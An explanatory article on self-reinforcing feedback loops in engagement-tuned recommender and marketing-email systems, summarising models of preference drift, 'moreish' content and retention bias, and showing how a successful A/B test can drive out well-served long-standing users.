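# Positive feedback loops and churn in automatically tuned recommendation and email systems

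## What an automatically tuned system is and how a feedback loop forms

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what people see on an online service, such as the videos in a feed, the songs in a playlist or the products on a shop's front page. Similar software decides which marketing emails and push notifications (alerts an app puts on a phone's screen) go to which customers, and when. Many large services tune both automatically, repeatedly adjusting what the system shows or sends to raise a measured signal, with little human review of each change. The signal usually comes from the users' own behaviour, so what the system shows people affects what they do, which in turn affects what it shows them next.

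Nobody could review these decisions one by one. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that decides whether and when to send each notification on Douyin, a ByteDance app with over a billion users. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) follows a delivery app's messaging system through seven months in which the software kept choosing the wording, hour and channel for each person, but no marketer added to or refined its material.

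### What companies measure

Engagement is recorded use, such as clicks, opens, replies and time spent. Satisfaction is users' own judgment of how good the service is for them. It can differ from engagement, since someone can scroll for an hour and regret it. Retention is the share of users who are still active, subscribed or paying after a given period. Churn is users leaving, whether they cancel an account, unsubscribe, turn off notifications or just stop returning. A loyal user is one who has used the service for a long time or uses it heavily and regularly, though studies set different thresholds.

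A company that cares most about satisfaction and retention may still tune its system for engagement. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, attribute this to sparse data and delayed feedback. A click arrives within seconds, but a cancellation may come months later and be hard to trace to any of several thousand recommendations. Engineers therefore use a proxy, an easily measured signal that stands in for the outcome they want. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, designed a notification system at Twitter to maximise opens over time, though they acknowledge that an open does not guarantee that the user got any value from it.

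Companies usually judge a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares the results. To measure a lasting effect, a company can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who go without the change for a long time. Jeunen and colleagues' holdout group, about a tenth of their users, received the company's ordinary messages for all eleven months of the trial. These tests can use proxies too. Wei, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System*, could not wait a year to learn what LinkedIn's new customers were worth, so they compared the two versions mainly on predicted value.

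### One cycle of a recommender

The cycle begins with a log of what each user saw and did. Explicit ratings are scarce, so the log consists mostly of clicks, purchases and viewing time. Engineers train a model on this log to estimate a score, s(u, i, c), which is roughly the chance that user u will engage with item i in context c (the hour, the device, recent activity).

Matrix factorisation became a dominant recommendation method around the time of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that began in 2006. It gives every user and every item a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the inner product. If the lists had only two entries, one for comedy and one for drama, a film at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.74 for a user at (0.9, 0.1), and a film at (0.1, 0.9) would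 score 0.18. Current systems produce the lists with neural networks but often compare them in the same way. The software sorts the candidates by score and shows the top ones. The user clicks on some of them, the system adds those clicks to its log, the model trains on the longer log, and the cycle repeats.

The log is the weak point because it only captures responses to what the system showed people. If a user doesn't click on a drama, they may dislike dramas or may never have seen it. Items near the top of a page also get more attention regardless of their merits. If the model slightly underrates a user's taste for drama, dramas slip down the page, the user clicks on fewer of them, and the next training run has less evidence to correct the mistake. De Pasquale and colleagues describe small distortions compounding in this way. The same can happen across all of a user's recommendations. Users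 whom the model predicts badly get less relevant recommendations, engage less, and so generate less of the data that would improve the predictions.

### One cycle of an email system

Unlike most feeds, an email system can send a user nothing. LinkedIn's system, as Wei and colleagues describe it, runs in regular batches, for instance weekly. Marketers create the campaigns and list the members each one might suit, and the software can add similar members to those lists. Models then estimate how likely each member is to convert after a given email (by starting a free trial or submitting a business inquiry, for example) and how likely they are to unsubscribe. Other systems, including Twitter's, predict opens instead.

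Next the software chooses whom to mail. LinkedIn's older rule took the conversion probability, subtracted a fixed multiple of the unsubscription probability, and sent each member the top-scoring emails up to a frequency cap. The newer version treats the whole mailing as one optimisation problem. Let a be 1 if member u gets email j and 0 if not, p the probability of conversion, v the long-term value of that conversion, and q the probability of unsubscribing. The software looks for the set of sends that maximises

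Σ a(u,j) · p(u,j) · v(u,j), subject to Σ a(u,j) · q(u,j) ≤ C,

where C is the number of unsubscriptions that the company will accept in that round. Further constraints cap the emails per member and set a minimum volume for business and for consumer products. Members then open, buy, ignore or unsubscribe, and their responses go into the data for later rounds.

Unsubscribing affects those data differently from ignoring an email, because a person who has left the list supplies no more responses to learn from. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, call unsubscribes irreversible. Suppose 200 people on a list of 1,000 open a typical email, an open rate of 20%. If 200 of the others unsubscribe, the rate rises to 25% although nobody is opening more, and a team watching only the open rate would think the emails had improved. The rise is a selection effect, a distortion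 that occurs when the people observed (here, those who stayed) differ from those who are missing.

### Positive and negative loops

In a positive, or self-reinforcing, feedback loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, when a user opens a few emails, the system predicts a higher chance of another open, sends more emails, and records more opens. Such a loop can be very bad for the people in it. A negative loop counteracts the original change, as a thermostat does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) draws a related distinction between self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. Its example of a self-negating prediction is a hospital model whose warning triggers follow-up care, which then prevents the readmission the model predicted. A retention offer to a customer who seems about to leave is meant to work the same way.

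Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that many authors use "negative" simply to mean harmful, and warn against assuming that a positive loop must grow without limit. Part of the loop may saturate. For example, a weekly cap on emails stops the growth in volume however favorable the predictions become. The system may then reach a steady state, where user arrivals and departures balance and the mix of users stops changing. This state can still be poor, and stable dashboard metrics won't reveal that.

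### Where a loop can enter

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and classified feedback loops by which part of the process the system's decisions change. They found five kinds, which affect who is in the data, what is recorded, and what the people themselves are like.

The sampling loop concerns who is there at all. People who get poor service leave, and the system then learns from those who remain. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers: they stop using it, the new recordings come from native speakers, and the product may get worse still for anyone with an accent. (In their simulation of a recommender, one of two user groups dwindles to a small minority.)

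Three of the loops affect the recorded data. In the model loop, the system gets a usable response only for items it chose to recommend. When Pagan and colleagues simulated this, predictions quickly became accurate for the group more interested in the item but stayed poor for much longer for the other group. In the feature loop, the system's choices change the user data it uses for later predictions, such as viewing time or the share of recommended items clicked. This loop can be benign. In their simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, and the loop removed the error as new observations came in.

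In the more troubling outcome loop, the recommendation itself makes a click more likely, and the retrained model then treats the extra clicks as evidence of interest. The simulation raised the chance of a click by 20% for recommended items and cut it by 20% for the rest. Predictions drifted away from users' real interests until they settled at a persistent error. Pagan and colleagues point out that users may keep getting items they have no interest in because they clicked on similar ones in the past.

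Finally, in an individual loop, the person changes. Someone who sees a steady run of articles on one side of a political question may move towards that side. In a click log this can look just like an outcome loop, since both produce more clicks on the same kind of item. The difference matters for churn because a user whose tastes have shifted may be content, while one who clicks only because nothing else is on offer may be close to leaving. Several loops can also run at once, which makes them even harder to tell apart.

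The concern in machine-learning engineering goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their work at Google to warn that models that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour. They thought the hardest case was the hidden loop, in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, one program may pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews, and a change to either alters the clicks on both.

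### How loyal users could lose

Nothing so far shows that loyal users in particular fare badly. This could happen in three plausible ways, each a hypothesis that needs evidence from real services.

Loyal users get the most messages because they respond the most. O'Brien and colleagues show that a system that looks only at the immediate response always sends, because each notification adds some chance of an open, however small, and the annoyance comes too late to be counted. A common fix is to send only when the predicted chance of an open exceeds a threshold, but frequent openers clear a given threshold more often. Standard allocation models also tend to send more to these users. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model for assigning emails and notifications under frequency caps and a budget, and lists among the model's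 limitations that it adds up predicted effects and leaves out fatigue. In a model like that, a fifth email to the same person counts for as much as it would if the first four had never been sent, so the best responders tend to reach their cap first.

How far this happens depends on what the designers count. Twitter set different daily limits and thresholds for six types of user, grouped by how they dealt with notifications. LinkedIn limits total unsubscriptions, which protects the list as a whole more than any individual member. Douyin's system subtracts a penalty when users turn notifications off, and its reward for bringing someone back drops to zero once that person is active, so there is little incentive to message people who would have come anyway. Loyal users may well get more messages because they want them. Support for the hypothesis would therefore require evidence that frequent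 responders stay longer or are happier when they receive fewer messages, not just that they receive many.

A loyal user's choices may also narrow to what that user clicked before. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that ranking purely by relevance can produce narrow, self-reinforcing patterns even when the predictions are accurate. A long-standing user has been through the cycle more times than newer users, so any narrowing has had longer to build up. But that user has also left a longer record, which should give a better picture of varied tastes. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Falling variety would not prove harm either, because some people have settled tastes.

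In the remaining route, the company retunes the system for newer or less active people, at the expense of those who were already happy with it. Daily active users, the number of people who use a service on a given day, is a key measure at Twitter and many other companies. People who already come every day can't raise it, so any increase has to come from others, such as those who have drifted away. The trial by Jeunen and colleagues is an example of tuning aimed at such people, since its 8.8 million users had all been inactive for some time. The trial didn't include regular customers, so it can't show whether they suffered.

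This is in tension with the idea that loyal users get too many messages. A system tuned to increase opens will favour the most responsive users, while one tuned to increase additional active days may give them very little weight. A company could easily run both, with an email programme that favours regular users and a feed tuned for everyone else.

An ordinary A/B test can miss the harm that retuning does to some users. Suppose a redesign leads 90 light users to make one more visit a month each and 10 heavy users to make four fewer each. Total visits rise by 50 a month, so the test counts as a success and the company ships the change to everybody. Only a breakdown by tenure or prior activity would show that the heaviest users were visiting less.

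## Models in which tuning to clicks feeds on itself

A mathematical model of a feedback loop can show which assumptions are enough to make the loop run away, and what would stop it. Its builders decide how its users respond, so it can't show how often this happens on real services. The models here cover recommendations rather than email, and most follow one typical user, so they offer only indirect evidence about loyal users.

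### How interests can run to extremes

Suppose clicking on a kind of video makes a person like that kind slightly more, and ignoring it makes them like it slightly less. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) works out when such changes go on without limit.

Their model represents a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. The chance of a click is σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). This comes to 50% when μ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 27% when it is −1. Each time the system shows the item, the user's interest moves by a small step δ:

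μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ after a click,

μ(t+1) = μ(t) − δ after no click.

If δ is positive, the average change per showing is δ(2σ(μ) − 1), which is a gain of 0.46δ at μ = 1 and an equal loss at μ = −1. A mildly interested user therefore tends to become more interested, and so more likely to click again, while a mildly uninterested user tends to lose interest. At μ = 0 the average change is zero, but a few chance clicks are enough to push μ above zero, where it tends to keep rising.

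Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove two versions of the result, both for an item that the system keeps showing forever. The weak version requires only that there be some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Interest will then pass any limit, though it may come back. Given unlimited time, even an interest that nearly always returns to the middle can be degenerate in this weak sense.

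Interest leaves the middle for good only if two more conditions hold. No single step can exceed some maximum size, and far from the middle the average step must point outwards by at least a fixed amount. The update rule with a positive δ meets both, since a very keen user clicks almost every time and so their interest rises by nearly δ per showing on average. This may still be slow. If δ is 0.01, an interest of 1 needs at least 200 showings to reach 3, where the chance of a click is 95%.

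The way a recommender chooses items affects how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 possible items, of which the system showed five at each of 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest by far with a recommender that had perfect information about which items the user's interest would grow in most quickly. Next came one that had perfect information about the user's current interests, then two standard learning algorithms that mix proven items with uncertain ones, and finally random choice. With every recommender except the random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

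When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the scores of the recommender that knew the user's current interests, the drift sped up, because the errors happened to bring up items in which interest could grow faster. Larger errors slowed it down. A steady supply of new items was a more reliable way to limit the drift, as long as the algorithm tried them. One of the learning algorithms, which always shows untried items first, nearly stopped the drift even when the catalogue grew at a slowing rate. The other needed a catalogue that grew at a constant rate. With the two all-knowing recommenders, the drift continued regardless.

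These results depend on how people respond to repetition. In a simpler version of the model, a person's interest in an item, μ, follows μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b, where b is a constant push. If k is above zero, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system shows the item. Someone who tires of an item as they see more of it could easily have a k in this second range. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly, so a company would need a proxy for it to find out which case applies.

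### When the recommender adapts as well

In that model a click on one comedy tells the system nothing about other comedies, which is unlike most real recommenders. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, make this criticism and put a drifting user inside a matrix-factorisation system. If an item's score is s, the system predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s). The user's real probability is a little different:

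real probability = σ(s) + γ · h(s) · g(s), where g(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The drift function g is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the others, and its magnitude shrinks for extreme scores because people with firm opinions are hard to persuade. The factor h(s), which is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

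For an item with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the real chance is 79%. After a few showings, the item has received more likes than predicted, so the system raises its score. At a score of 1, the system predicts 73%, but the real chance has also risen, to 85%, so the prediction is still too low and the system keeps raising the score.

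Kalimeris and colleagues looked for a resting point, where neither the user nor the system would change any more. They proved that if the items vary enough, the only resting point is a user with no preferences at all, and that it is unstable. From any other start, each update makes the user's list of numbers larger on average. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so the user's likes and dislikes both grow stronger. They did not prove how fast this happens. The result also assumes that users always respond more strongly than predicted. If people responded a little less warmly than predicted to things they already liked, the scores would move back toward zero by the same mathematics.

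Kalimeris and colleagues ran simulations that started from real film and song ratings, using the 50 people with the most ratings in each dataset. These heavy users' scores moved towards the extremes, but the simulations imposed that drift and included no light users for comparison, so they don't show that heavy users are more prone to it.

In another simulation, possibly objectionable content made up only 1% of the 100,000 items, and the simulated users started out with tastes that matched it. The system recommended this content more and more, even when Kalimeris and colleagues cut its share of the catalogue to 0.1%. Clicks on ordinary items that resembled it also moved a user's profile toward it, so removing most of this content did little to protect the users most drawn to it. Slowing down the updates to each user's profile worked better.

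Kalimeris and colleagues then tried a related remedy on a real video recommender at Facebook. A classifier estimated whether each video contained borderline nudity, which the site allowed but some people might mind, especially after seeing a lot of it. The researchers chose users for whom such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For a treatment group of 37,000, the system multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw progressively less borderline content, and its likes, comments and other interactions with videos rose by up to 2%.

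This is useful evidence because engagement rose even though the change went against what the ranking system had learned about these users. The system had apparently been showing them more borderline video than was good even for its own target. The experiment doesn't show why they saw so much of it. A feedback loop is one explanation, but the ranking may have overrated these videos from the start. The experiment also measured interactions over three weeks rather than satisfaction or retention, and it selected people by what they had seen, with no breakdown by tenure or activity.

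### Narrowing over months of retraining

Most recommenders are retrained on a schedule, and their users also buy or listen to many things that no recommender suggested. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates both, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm. The researchers dropped people who were active for less than three months of any year, which left 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners who were fairly regular users.

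Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the real person had. Some choices came from a list of 20 recommendations, and the rest came from a model of what the person would pick unaided. Barlacchi and colleagues varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, which they call the adoption rate, from 0 to 100%. They tested eight recommenders and retrained each one every month for 24 months on the simulated choices.

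They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 if a person plays all their artists equally often and approaches 1 if one artist gets nearly all the plays. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more even habits, by a large margin on Last.fm and a small one on Amazon. A researcher who looked only at the end point could conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

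Over time, however, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, on both datasets and with all eight recommenders. Heavier reliance on recommendations made users' habits more diverse at first, but those habits then narrowed in much the same way as everyone else's. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop.

But the decline also appeared at an adoption rate of zero, where users never used the recommendations. A likely cause there is the model of unaided choice, which favours repetition because it draws 40% of the options from what the person has already chosen most often and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. Users who took every choice from the recommendations also narrowed their range. So in this simulation either habit or the recommender was enough to cause the decline, and a long-standing customer's shrinking range of purchases would not by itself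 show which was responsible.

The effect on the whole population depended much more on which recommender was used. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient across all products from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, so a few products took nearly all the sales. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. The changes on the Last.fm data were mild.

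These results are not direct evidence about churn. The simulation copied each person's daily number of purchases from the real records, so nobody in it could get bored and buy less, or leave.

### Why more use need not mean more satisfaction

The models so far are about whether tastes narrow. But a person with stable tastes could still use a service more while getting less out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen even when a company wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay.

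They divide the user into two parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while "system 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. It is like eating from a bowl of potato chips: a hand goes on reaching for the next one after its owner would rather have stopped. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants content.
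- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in the time it takes to consume one item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While system 2 still wants content, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, system 2 would like to leave but can't until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W, because the person gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the two phases gives

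user utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

time on site = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), counted in items.

If the utility of a visit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app in the first place, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the part of the visit the person wants lasts five items and is worth 5. The company then makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness p | Time on site if the user visits | Utility of a visit | What the user does |
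|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 4.75 | visits |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | visits |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 | is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | stays away |

Raising moreishness from 0.2 to 0.75 increases time on site by more than half and cuts the user's utility by more than half. The user still comes, because a visit is still slightly better than the alternative. A team tuning for time would count this as a success and raise moreishness further. Time on site peaks at 10 items, where the user's utility reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises time always leaves the user with zero utility. If moreishness then rises even slightly, the user goes from peak engagement to quitting "cold turkey".

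Kleinberg and colleagues remark, without offering data, that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the most engaged users. Still, of all these models, theirs gives the clearest reason to think that heavy use could come before departure. A simple warning system that waits for activity to decline would miss these departures, because in the model activity does not decline first.

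A company can't tell from time on site which kind of improvement it has made. If p were 0 and q rose to 0.875, the user would consume eight items per visit, the same as with p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, but the visit would be worth 8 instead of 2. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would show no difference between the two versions.

Moreish content can be good for users, because moreish things are often more enjoyable too. If the value of an item in the example rose with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, the user's utility would climb from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then fall to zero at about p = 0.9. Up to the peak, a company that tuned for time would also make its users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide to utility overall if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement can also diverge from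 utility without moreishness, when content keeps people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for. An example is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The sudden exit depends on users judging accurately what a typical visit is worth. Real people may misjudge this or keep visiting out of habit. The model omits habit, so past use has no effect on how much a person wants to visit today. If habit were included, I would expect some users to stay well past the point where they should leave, which would make it harder to trace departures to the feed change that caused them.

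### Tastes that go undiscovered or wear out

A system can also fail its users by never detecting what they would have loved. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows two items per visit. Each item is either popular, with a modest value to everyone, or niche. A small fraction f of users are fans of the niche type and value it at (1 − f)/f, while everyone else values it at −1. If 1% of users are fans, they value it at 99. Users choose whichever option suits them best at the time, which may be neither item.

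If fans of niche items are rare enough, showing everybody two popular items forever gets the most engagement, but the system then never learns who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, and switches to two popular ones as soon as the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan.

How much engagement this policy loses depends on how far ahead the company looks, which the model represents with a discount factor, the weight of each visit relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.99, the mixed start lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. A company that cares only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility. The long-run loss is small because the experiment is short. When fans are very rare, a user who isn't one sees the niche item on only about 1.1 visits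 on average before the system stops showing it.

The 53% is an average gain, and nearly all of it goes to the few fans, whose enjoyment is set higher in the model the rarer they are. The typical user gains nothing and has a slightly worse first visit. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where tastes were less extremely spread and the system started with no information about that spread. But tastes in their model never change, nobody tires of anything and nobody leaves for good, so it can't show whether the neglected fans would cancel.

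A newer model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 as "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", centres on boredom. Knight summarises the paper in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In Knight's model, people enjoy a style of music or film more as they get to know it, up to a point, and then less as it goes stale. Engagement therefore depends on both how good something is and how familiar it is. A poor response may mean that a song is bad or that the listener needs to hear it a few more times.

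Knight describes two ways for a recommender to go wrong. The first is to optimize over too short a period. If a listener needs ten plays to warm to a new style and the company's test ends after four, the system will drop the style even if it models accurately how tastes develop, because the reward comes after the test is over. The second is to treat tastes as fixed when the system's own recommendations are shaping them. The system then settles into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way, so its data don't reveal the mistake. For example, it might correctly predict that listeners will tire of each hit within weeks without modeling the cause, which is that it plays the hit constantly.

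This leads to Knight's most surprising result, that a moderately inaccurate recommender can leave listeners better off in the long run. Its mistakes give listeners a break from overplayed material and introduce them to unfamiliar material. Too much error leaves listeners worse off again because the recommendations stop being useful. A company could get the same benefit by adding variety on purpose.

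Knight's listeners are nearly the opposite of the users in the model by Jiang and colleagues, who grow ever keener on what they click and would have no reason to leave. If Knight is right about staleness, the shape of the curve suggests that long-standing users are the most exposed to it, because they have had the most time to pass the peak. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that Knight's paper analyses no subscriber data and doesn't estimate how many people cancel out of boredom. As a test, Knight's paper proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human curators and tracking how people respond as their exposure grows.

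### What can weaken the loop

Real people click by accident, have odd moods and forget things they used to like, so they are less consistent than the users in most of these models. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added such irregularities to the model of Jiang and colleagues to see whether the drift would still occur.

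Khritankov and Pilkevich modeled random noise by letting the user's interest vary around its current level at each step, with no bias up or down. They proved that interest still grows without limit if the system settles on a fixed set of items, and in their simulations more noise only slowed the growth. This happens because the noise cancels out over many showings, while the small push from each click adds up.

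Forgetting was much more effective. In a second version, the user's interest has a probability r of returning to its starting level at each step. The average growth since the last reset is then at most the average step multiplied by (1/r − 1). With an average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a reset, the limit is about 0.5, on a scale where starting interests range from −1 to 1. So even occasional resets stop interest from growing without limit, on average. Khritankov and Pilkevich didn't estimate r from real behaviour, and it probably differs a lot between a passing craze and a lifelong hobby.

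Users may also notice what a recommender is doing and act on it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in a laboratory with a music player they had built. They varied what they told participants about the recommendation algorithm and what participants stood to gain from influencing it, and found that people adapt their behaviour to shape later recommendations. This makes click logs harder to interpret, since a user may skip a song they like to avoid a week of similar ones.

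Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, work out what happens if users hold back to protect their own opinions. An opinion x lies between −1 (firmly against something) and 1 (firmly for it), and u is the position of the recommended item on the same scale. If the user clicks, the next opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion x₀, the current opinion and the item:

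new x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u.

If the user doesn't click, the item drops out and the other two weights grow to fill the gap:

new x = (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β).

The weights α and β say how strongly people hold on to their original and current opinions. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, and a user starts at −1 while the system keeps recommending items at +1. A user who always clicks ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour of something they used to oppose. One who clicks less and less, and eventually stops, drifts back to −1. A third user clicks less only when their opinion has moved too far. If they tolerate a shift of 0.5, their opinion settles no higher than −0.5, and they can keep using the service.

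Users lose some enjoyment by holding back, but Mollabagher and Naghizadeh identify conditions under which it is still the better choice overall. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to a social recommender system. The protection depends on users remembering their original opinion and being able to tell how far they have moved from it. It also depends on the assumption that life outside the platform pulls them back once they stop clicking. Someone whose taste in music has changed over five years of daily listening may not notice the change, or may not want the old taste back.

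The company can't easily tell a user who is holding back from one who is losing interest, because both click less. A user whose strategy is to click less and less eventually stops using the service, just as one who lost interest would, and that ends the loop.

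## Models of who leaves, and how a successful test can drive out loyal users

The models so far mostly follow one user and end when that user leaves. A real service constantly loses and gains users, and a change to its recommendations alters which users remain. This affects the data on which the system trains and the company's A/B tests, which measure the people present while the test runs.

### A service that people join and leave

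*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a mature service that gains the same number of new users in every period. Ma, who works at the reviews site Yelp, sorts users by two traits. The first trait, which the system can observe from past activity, for example, determines how good a person's recommendations are. Their quality, q, is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for something like the share of recommended films the person watches. One segment, which I'll call the well-served, starts with q = 0.75, and the other, the poorly served, starts with q = 0.25.

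The second trait, e, is hidden from the system. It covers everything else that keeps someone on the service, such as personality, job or income, and it is also either 0.75 (strongly attached) or 0.25 (weakly attached). That makes four types of user. At the end of each period, a user leaves with probability

(1 − q)(1 − e).

A well-served, strongly attached user has a 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% chance of leaving in each period and stays for 16 periods on average. For a poorly served, weakly attached user, the chance is 56% and the average stay is less than two periods.

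In the steady state, each type's departures equal its arrivals, so the number of users of a type is its arrivals divided by its chance of leaving. A parameter α sets how the two traits are correlated. In Ma's worked example, α is 1/4, which makes the traits unrelated and the four types equally common among newcomers.

Suppose a period is a month and 100,000 people join each month, 25,000 of each type. The service then has 25,000/0.0625 = 400,000 users of the most loyal type and 44,000 of the least loyal. The total across all types is 711,000, or 7.11 in Ma's units, where one unit is the number of people who join in one period. Three quarters of these users are well-served, compared with half of the newcomers.

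In Ma's model, about 95% of users who have been there for at least a year are well-served. A change that hurts well-served users therefore hurts nearly all the long-standing users, even though Ma doesn't define loyal users by tenure.

### A test that succeeds and a service that shrinks

The company now tries a new algorithm that raises quality for poorly served users from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it for well-served users from 0.75 to 0.703. In a one-month A/B test, average quality rises from 0.625 to about 0.637 and monthly churn falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Because both measures improve, the company gives the new algorithm to everybody.

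| Type of user | Monthly chance of leaving, old | New | Users in steady state, old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served, strongly attached | 6.3% | 7.4% | 400,000 | 337,000 |
| Well-served, weakly attached | 18.8% | 22.3% | 133,000 | 112,000 |
| Poorly served, strongly attached | 18.8% | 14.1% | 133,000 | 178,000 |
| Poorly served, weakly attached | 56.3% | 42.2% | 44,000 | 59,000 |
| Everyone | 14.1% | 14.6% | 711,000 | 686,000 |

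In the new steady state, the service has lost 25,000 users and average quality has dropped to about 0.611, below its starting value. The well-served segment has shrunk from 533,000 to 449,000 users (5.33 to 4.49 in Ma's units). The poorly served segment has grown, but not by enough to offset that loss.

The test is misleading because the two segments lose equal numbers of people in the old steady state, even though one is three times the size of the other. Each segment gains 50,000 people a month, so each also loses 50,000. The new algorithm raises monthly departures among well-served users by 19%, to about 59,000, and cuts them among poorly served users by 25%, to 37,500. Total departures fall from 100,000 to about 97,000, so the service grows for a while.

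The gain levels off quickly because poorly served people still don't stay long, so their segment soon gets close to its new size. The loss comes from well-served, strongly attached users, who now stay about 13.5 months instead of 16, and it takes years to show up fully in the total. In the end, the well-served segment shrinks by 16% from 533,000, a loss of about 85,000 people, while the other grows by a third from 178,000, a gain of about 59,000.

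The test results are linear in q, but each segment's steady-state size is proportional to 1/(1 − q), which climbs steeply as q approaches 1. A short test therefore undervalues any change in quality for people who are already well served. It can also make a beneficial change look harmful. An algorithm that raised quality to 0.8 for the well-served segment and cut it to 0.05 for the other would look worse on both measures in a one-month test, yet the service would eventually grow to about 807,000 users.

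Running the test for longer only partly solves the problem. The number of users peaks at about 715,000 after two months and stays above its old level until the seventh month. After a year it has fallen to about 705,000, and only a quarter of the eventual loss has occurred. A half-year test that counted everyone on each version, including people who joined during the test, could therefore favour the new algorithm.

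Whether the company sees the problem depends on which users it counts. If it followed only the users present at the start, it would find that fewer of them remained after three months under the new algorithm than under the old one. If it split the results by segment (or, less precisely, by tenure), it could see the problem in the first month, when churn among well-served users rises from 9.4% to 11.1%. Comparing average quality with churn wouldn't reveal the problem, because in this example the two measures always agree in a one-month test.

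### How likely the reversal is

Ma proves that an algorithm can pass its test and still leave the service with fewer users only if the proportional gain in quality for poorly served users is more than nine times the proportional loss for well-served users. In the example, the gain is 75% and the loss is 6.25%, a ratio of twelve. If quality for the well-served falls to 0.703, quality for the others has to end up between about 0.39 and 0.49. Below that range the algorithm fails its test, and above it the service ends up with more users.

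Ma also proves that, with α at 1/4, such a change exists whenever the two segments start with different quality. The proof doesn't establish how often engineers come across one. Ma points out that a developer could make one by accident when trying to improve the service for a neglected segment and accepting what looks like a minor loss elsewhere.

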